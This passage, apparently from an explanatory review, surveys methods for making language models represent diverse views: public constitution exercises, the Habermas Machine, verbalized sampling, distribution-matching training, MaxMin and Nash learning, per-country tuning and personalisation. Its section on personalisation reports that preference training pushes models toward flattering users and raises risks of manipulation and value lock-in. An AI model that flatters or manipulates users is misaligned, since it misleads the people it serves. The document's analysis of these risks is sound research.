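A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. One with 95% and 20% scores 0.19, even if the first group is much larger. A small group can therefore block a principle the majority supports, but it can't get its own principle adopted without the larger group's support.

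The participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, or personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither side's statement reached the final list, but a request for balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation did. This method produces a list of what people already agree on, so it provides no guidance on the disputes where a chatbot needs it most.

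About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The researchers trained one model on each list, and the two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on nine dimensions, including disability and physical appearance. The two models' answers reflected similar political views, which suggests that broad principles don't change a model's politics much, at least when the lists share half their content. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models.

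OpenAI's August 2025 exercise, called collective alignment, asked people about replies instead of principles. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible replies to prompts on which values differ, and explained their choices. A model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI looked for where the two rankings differed. People mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed some and rejected others. For example, it rejected a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences because it considered this too open to abuse.

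People who all favour "balance" can still disagree about a particular answer on immigration, so ranking concrete replies reveals disagreements that a vote on abstract principles would miss. But participants could choose only among the replies they saw, which can hide a view that many people hold, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed with preference data. The thousand participants were also spread over many countries, so there were few from any one of them.

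In both exercises the company chose the questions and kept the final decision. OpenAI may have had good reason to reject tailored political content, since a majority can want something that harms others. Under these conditions the public is only consulted, and its influence depends on how openly the company reports what it rejected. The company is now inviting comments on the October 2026 version, according to 林.

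### Consensus on purpose

A group may want a consensus answer, for instance when it has to make a decision together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system for this at Google DeepMind, the Habermas Machine, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion can lead people to agreement.

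A small group of people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a reward model predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to select the leading statements, which the participants then rank themselves. Participants write criticisms of the winning statement, the language model drafts revised versions, and the group ranks those.

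The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

The researchers also turned opinions and statements into embeddings to see what happened to dissent. They found that successful statements included dissenters' points while still respecting the majority's position. The round of criticism gave dissenters a second chance to change the text, which people don't get when a reward model pools thousands of raters' judgments.

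The Habermas Machine also combines rankings differently. It uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. In the earlier example with 100 raters, it would choose A, the first choice of 60 of them, while pooled training chooses B. The system still reaches compromises, because its model is given everyone's opinions when it writes the candidate statements.

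The 56% preference for the system over human mediators is a modest lead. The system doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a misconception can endorse a clear, well-written statement of it. Division may also have fallen because some people gave way to the majority without being persuaded.

The participants knew they were helping to write a joint statement, and they had seen and criticised the drafts. A person who asks a chatbot about the voting age hasn't taken part in such a process. If the chatbot replied with one group's final statement, that person would see a position most of the group could accept, but not what its members had initially believed or who still disagreed.

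## Which changes to training or prompting widen representation, and at what cost?

A developer who wants a chatbot to show the disagreement behind a consensus can change the prompt, the training objective, how training combines raters' preferences, or the number of models it uses. Changing the prompt is cheapest and works on finished commercial chatbots. Retraining can make a model match a population's opinions much more closely, but researchers have tried it mainly on small models, and often only with multiple-choice questions.

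### Asking for several answers at once

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may give the same one each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute this to raters' typicality bias and propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, and the model writes five different jokes with a number beside each. The user can read the whole list, or a program can pick one joke at random, weighted by those numbers.

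A tuned model tends to give its single most probable reply, which for "tell me a joke" is one particular joke. Asking for a set of jokes with probabilities produces more variety because the most probable reply to that request is a varied set. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o estimated public opinion better than it imitated individual respondents.

In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Human ratings of the texts rose by about a quarter. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested GPT, Claude, Gemini and several open models, and found that the more capable models benefited more. They found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Users who want more unusual answers can ask for only those below a certain probability.

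Asking for several answers makes the reply longer, and quality drops if the user asks for too many at once. The researchers therefore asked for about five at a time and repeated the request when they needed more.

Most of their tests used stories, jokes, simulated dialogues and questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, so there is little evidence on contested opinions. The probabilities also aren't shares of any real population. One list of US states, for example, gave California 25% and Alaska 17%. If a user asked about income inequality, the list might well include all four policies from the imagined survey, but the numbers beside them would be the model's guesses.

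### Teaching a model to draw from the percentages it states

A simulated survey needs answers in the right proportions, and small models are very bad at producing them. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told Qwen 2.5 1.5B to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 68%, although it could usually name the distribution it was supposed to follow.

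Verbalized sampling hardly helped Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On 100 distributions of unfamiliar kinds, it reduced the typical error from 0.59 to 0.52, where 0 means as accurate as a perfect sampler. The percentages the model wrote in its lists were as wrong as its draws, which shows that the method depends on a model that can state sensible percentages. The earlier, better results came from far larger models, so this doesn't refute them.

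Arabi and colleagues therefore changed the model with reinforcement learning. The model answers each prompt many times, in groups of 64, and each answer earns

reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − share of the other 63 answers that match it)

Suppose the target is the imagined survey, and 63 of the 64 answers are "minimum wage" and one is "tax cuts". Each minimum-wage answer gets a reward of 2 × (0.55 − 62/63) = −0.87, and the tax-cut answer gets 2 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.20. Training then makes the minimum-wage answer less likely and the tax-cut answer more likely. Giving all 64 answers the same score would not work, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which would leave every answer with zero.

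The researchers trained the model on two kinds of prompt. One gave the percentage of people in a country who chose each answer to an opinion question, and the other described an urn of coloured balls. On new prompts of both kinds, training removed 80% to 92% of the error. It also removed 61% to 72% of the error on a task the model had not been trained on, about the book preferences of demographic groups.

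All of these prompts stated the percentages, which ordinary users can't be expected to supply. When the researchers left the percentages out, so that the model had to infer them from clues such as the respondent's country, training still removed 56% to 69% of the error. That test included urns as well as opinions, so it doesn't show how much the model had learned about public opinion.

Training on opinions and urns lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.1 points. In a related experiment on mathematical distributions, this kind of reinforcement learning barely changed the MMLU score, while supervised training on the same targets lowered it by 10 points and lowered the score on a test of following instructions by 23. Each training run took one to three hours on a single graphics processor.

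The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, and the opinion questions had at most six. Extending it to written replies would require a way to judge whether two texts express the same view, which Arabi and colleagues leave for later work.

### Changing what training rewards

The KL penalty has two parts, which the usual objective weights with the same setting, β:

KL(tuned model ‖ starting model) = cross-entropy − entropy

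Entropy measures how widely the tuned model spreads its probability over different answers. Cross-entropy measures how improbable those answers are under the starting model. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each part its own weight:

maximise: average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Setting α equal to β gives back the usual objective. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the best tuned model gives A with probability q, where

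q / (1 − q) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ]^(β/α) × [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/α)

When α = 1, the raters' odds enter the formula unchanged. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the first factor is 1 and q equals p, so an answer that 55% of raters prefer appears in 55% of replies.

Setting β to 1 in the usual objective does the same for a starting model that gives each answer equally often, but it also gives full weight to any existing bias in the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives A only 10% of the time, although 80% of raters prefer it.

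| Objective | α | β | How often the tuned model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, weak penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | over 99.99% |
| Usual, strong penalty | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| Soft Preference Learning | 1 | 0.1 | 76% |

The last row comes close to the raters' 80%, which neither version of the usual objective does.

Soft Preference Learning can't repair a reward model that has already turned disagreement into a compromise. In the example with 100 raters and three answers, the compromise B would be favoured even with α = 1.

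It also preserves raters' mistakes along with their real disagreements. Slocum and colleagues suggest this is one reason quality fell when they set α high. Their best results came from values between the usual setting and α = 1, so in practice they gave up exact proportionality to maintain quality.

The usual way to get more varied text from a finished model is to raise its temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely but soon produces nonsense words. In tests on versions of Mistral 7B, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the temperature on all nine combinations of measures, and it beat several more refined sampling rules on six. One of the measures was how much a model's replies to the same prompt disagreed with each other. On hard school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, models trained with Soft Preference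 Learning solved 10% more than those trained with DPO, although DPO was better on easier problems. The main experiments did not compare the models' answers with a survey of real opinions, so the claim of proportional representation so far rests on theory.

Spectrum Tuning changes the supervised examples rather than the preference tuning. Sorensen assembled more than 40 datasets in which a request has many valid outputs, including people's differing judgments. The model learns to infer from the prompt which range of outputs is wanted and to produce that range. Sorensen reports that this made models better at following instructions, easier to steer, and less likely to collapse onto one answer. Similarly, in experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, enough survey answers brought small models close to the human level of variety. The main drawback is that developers need many people's answers to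 a question, while ordinary fine-tuning needs only one good answer.

Dierking and colleagues let the developer decide how often each view should appear. Their method, stance-distribution matching, adds a third term to the objective:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model) − λ × KL(shares of views ‖ target shares)

They prove that the extra term changes only how often each view appears. Among replies that express the same view, the model still favours the ones that raters like best, so it doesn't have to write worse arguments for the minority. The share of each view is then proportional to

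(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w, where w = λ / (β + λ)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would give one view 99% of the time and another 1%, and the target is 60% and 40%. The split becomes 92% and 8% when λ equals β, and about 70% and 30% when λ is nine times β. A weak penalty therefore leaves a view that ordinary tuning has almost eliminated far below its target share.

In the practical version, one model judges which prompts involve the disagreement, and another rates where each of several sampled replies falls between the two sides. This adds computation to training and introduces the judges' own errors. The method also pools replies across prompts, because matching the target on each prompt would take too many samples. A chatbot could therefore meet a 50/50 target by always supporting a higher minimum wage and always opposing rent control, and a user who asked about either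 policy would get only one side.

So far Dierking and colleagues have tried the method in two settings with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As training pushed the model towards one side of one cultural dimension, the views in its output moved closer to the target on another. They leave open how a developer should choose the target and whether the model stays steerable.

### Protecting the worst-off group or the average

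A developer who can identify groups of raters also has to decide how to weigh their interests against each other. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups by their choices and learns a reward model for each group. It then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst served. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, and notes that the method isn't designed to steer a model towards a particular minority.

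Nash learning from human feedback, by Munos and colleagues, replaces the single score per answer with a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It then looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. In the example with 100 raters, that is answer A every time, because A beats both B and C. Nash learning avoids the unwanted compromise, but it gives the minority nothing. In the inequality survey, it would always choose the minimum wage. It varies its answers only when no option beats all the others, for example when most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Slocum and colleagues note that such methods can produce proportional shares under some conditions, but need a complicated training set-up with several agents.

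The college-admissions chatbot shows how the rules differ. Suppose high-income customers, who are 80% of the total, rate a reply that mentions the Pell Grant 4 out of 10 and one that leaves it out 5. Low-income customers rate the two replies 9 and 1. Ignoring the KL penalty, each rule gives these results:

| Aim | How often the chatbot mentions the grant | High-income rating | Low-income rating | Average over all customers |
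|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority (Nash learning) | 0% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Help the worst-served group (MaxMin-RLHF) | 44% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Highest average rating | 100% | 4.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Protecting the worst-served group lowers the average here, because the low-income customers would gain far more from a constant mention than the others would lose. The rule also gives a very small group as much influence as a very large one, so the result depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups.

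Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far such rules can fall short of the highest average. A method's distortion is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. (For the majority's choice in the table, the ratio is 5.0 / 4.2, or about 1.2.) They prove that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee, while RLHF and DPO can have far higher distortion, in some cases without limit, depending on which pairs raters compare. This is a good reason to prefer Nash learning if the goal is average satisfaction, but a high average doesn't guarantee that minority views appear at all.

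### A separate model for each group

Training a separate model for each group avoids combining their preferences in one model. Modular Pluralism, by Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), connects a general chatbot to several smaller models, each trained on text from a different community. The chatbot can summarise all their comments in one reply, follow the community that best fits a request, or combine their answer probabilities, weighted by the size of each community. In principle, this covers all three kinds of pluralism. Adding a community means training only one small model, but someone has to find text that represents the community fairly. The test of how well the method matches countries' opinions again uses multiple-choice questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which reuses the test set, reports 2,088 questions and 28,763 question-country combinations.

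Good data for individual countries is scarce. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) created some from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, using the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. This produced about 500,000 comparisons without new raters.

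The researchers then used DPO to tune a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They tested the copies on 900 written dilemmas based on GLOBE, a different framework that describes countries by nine cultural dimensions. The gap between each copy's scores and its country's scores fell by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the untuned model which country the user was from reduced the gap by only 1.4% to 6.3%. Tuning did not reduce the copies' general knowledge.

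Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also noticed the difference, picking the tuned model's reply as more typical of their country's values 66% of the time. In Brazil alone the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance. The researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so users would probably notice less of a difference in ordinary conversations.

The five tuned models were much more alike than the five countries are, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles. Part of the improvement may therefore be a shift that all five models share. The data doesn't explain the lost variation, because a simple classifier could use it to identify a respondent's country 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data kept 30% of the variation, which is further evidence that it preserves variety better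 than preference tuning does.

Data that faithfully reflects people's views can also conflict with safety training. If a respondent thinks that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset includes replies that defend that view. The tuned models' answers on gender equality barely moved towards those of their countries, and Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues suspect that Llama's existing safety norms limited the change. Developers have to decide whether to keep such limits when they make a model less representative.

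Oh and colleagues trained reward models for seven countries on PRISM, using an existing general reward model as a reference. Their method drops comparisons on which the country's raters and the general model agree, since these add nothing specific to the country. It also gives less weight to comparisons on which the two disagree strongly. If the general model scores the reply the raters rejected three points higher than the one they preferred, the comparison counts about 5% as much as one where the two scores are nearly equal.

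The gains on PRISM were small. With one general reward model, the method predicted raters' choices correctly 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training on all the country's data. With a newer reward model, the best version of the method scored 63.0%, compared with 62.9%. On GlobalOpinionQA, similarity to the country's answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. However, the researchers reported results for only four countries, which they chose partly because the method had done well on them, and Australia's score fell slightly.

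Oh and colleagues use the weighting to avoid learning extreme or mistaken judgments, but a strong disagreement with the general model may also be a country's most distinctive preference. On comparisons where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, the tuned method was right only 29% of the time. Training only on those disagreements, with equal weights, raised this to 63% but cut overall accuracy to 47%. All the data was in English, even for Chile, Mexico and Israel, and Oh and colleagues did not train chatbots with these reward models.

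### Borrowing a panel of personas

Countries with little preference data may not be able to retrain a model. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and prompts it as four imaginary people from a country: one young, one middle-aged, one old, and one representing the whole country. Their outlooks come from the World Values Survey. The method averages the four personas' leanings between two options, makes smaller adjustments when they disagree, and then pulls each decision towards the average of its earlier decisions for that country.

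The main test used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, which millions of people in many countries have answered. Across 20 countries, the gap between the models' answers and people's preferences fell by 10% to 24% for six of seven models, and by 3% for the smallest. A prompt that simply described the country's values had almost no effect on the one model the researchers tried it on.

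Despite the paper's title, disagreement among the personas contributed little. Most of the gain came from averaging the four personas and from the pull towards earlier decisions. Simple averaging with the same pull did at least as well as the full method on six of the seven models. Using personas from the wrong country made the results only slightly worse, which means much of the improvement isn't specific to the country. Averaging produces less extreme choices, and the distance measure gives better scores to such choices in general.

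The method needs the model's score for each option, which many commercial services don't provide. It also doesn't reliably protect minorities within a country. On two models, at least one of the four personas lost out in just over half of the dilemmas, by the method's own measure.

### A model for each person

Countries and demographic groups may be the wrong units of representation. Sorensen used a model to infer a short written description of each person's values from their judgments. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the information useful for predicting further judgments, and groups based on them predicted people's answers far better than the same number of demographic groups did.

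Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further, arguing that training should aim at individuals. Pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a pooled model learns to be direct with everybody. Personalisation could help the 40% without making answers worse for the rest. It need not require a full model per user, because small add-ons can store each person's preferences. One existing system serves thousands of these add-ons from a single graphics processor.

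This argument is convincing for length, tone and technical depth, where users lose nothing by getting the style they prefer, but it is weaker for politics and morals. A user who hears only agreeable answers won't hear good objections, and because raters are known to prefer agreement, training on their ratings pushes a personalised model towards flattery. If each side of a dispute gets its own version of it, people also have less common ground to argue from. Gârbacea discusses these risks, along with manipulation, the loss of privacy, and "value lock-in", in which a system makes people so comfortable with their present values that they stop reconsidering them.

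Gârbacea proposes limits on what can vary between users. Style and level of detail can vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards such as user control and exposure to other views, and facts and safety rules stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea also argues that pooled training narrows opinion too, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

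The limits are hard to apply to the questions that matter most here. A personalised chatbot could give every user the same facts about the four inequality policies but list a different policy first for each user. It is unclear whether that counts as emphasis or as taking sides. Letting users openly choose a viewpoint avoids part of the problem, because they know why the answer leans their way. Gârbacea offers arguments but no experiment on flattery or division, so we don't know how well such safeguards would work.

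### Which method suits which kind of pluralism

Each method helps mainly with one or two of the three kinds of pluralism, and the amount of testing varies a good deal.

| Method | Kind of pluralism it mainly serves | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | Overton if the user sees the whole list, distributional if a program picks from it | Large commercial and open models, mostly on creative and open-ended tasks |
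| Training on stated percentages | Distributional | One 1.5-billion-parameter model, with short lists of options for opinions |
| Soft Preference Learning | Distributional | 7-billion-parameter models, on chat, mathematics and multiple choice |
| Spectrum Tuning | Distributional and steerable | Tasks from more than 40 datasets |
| Stance-distribution matching | Distributional, but across many questions | One 8-billion-parameter model, on written replies in two settings |
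| Modular Pluralism | All three, by design | Multiple choice for countries' opinions |
| Country-specific tuning with PLURAL | Steerable | Mainly an 8-billion-parameter model, on written dilemmas |
| Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization | Steerable | Two reward models, no finished chatbot |
| Persona panels | Steerable | Seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, mostly on two-option dilemmas |
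| Personalisation | Steerable, often without an explicit request | Mostly preferences about style and personal tasks |

The table omits MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning because they determine whose preferences should prevail, which none of the three kinds of pluralism does. A developer could combine either with a method that widens the range of answers. Any method that learns from comparisons would benefit from more varied candidate replies, which made minority values much easier to teach in experiments by Zhang, Milli and colleagues.

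The only one of these changes available to someone using a finished chatbot today is to ask for several answers, or for the main positions and who holds them. Developers have more options for distributional and steerable pluralism than for Overton pluralism, where a single reply covers the range of views, even though Overton pluralism is the kind most users would notice. None of the retraining experiments described here included asking people whether they found their own view in the reply.
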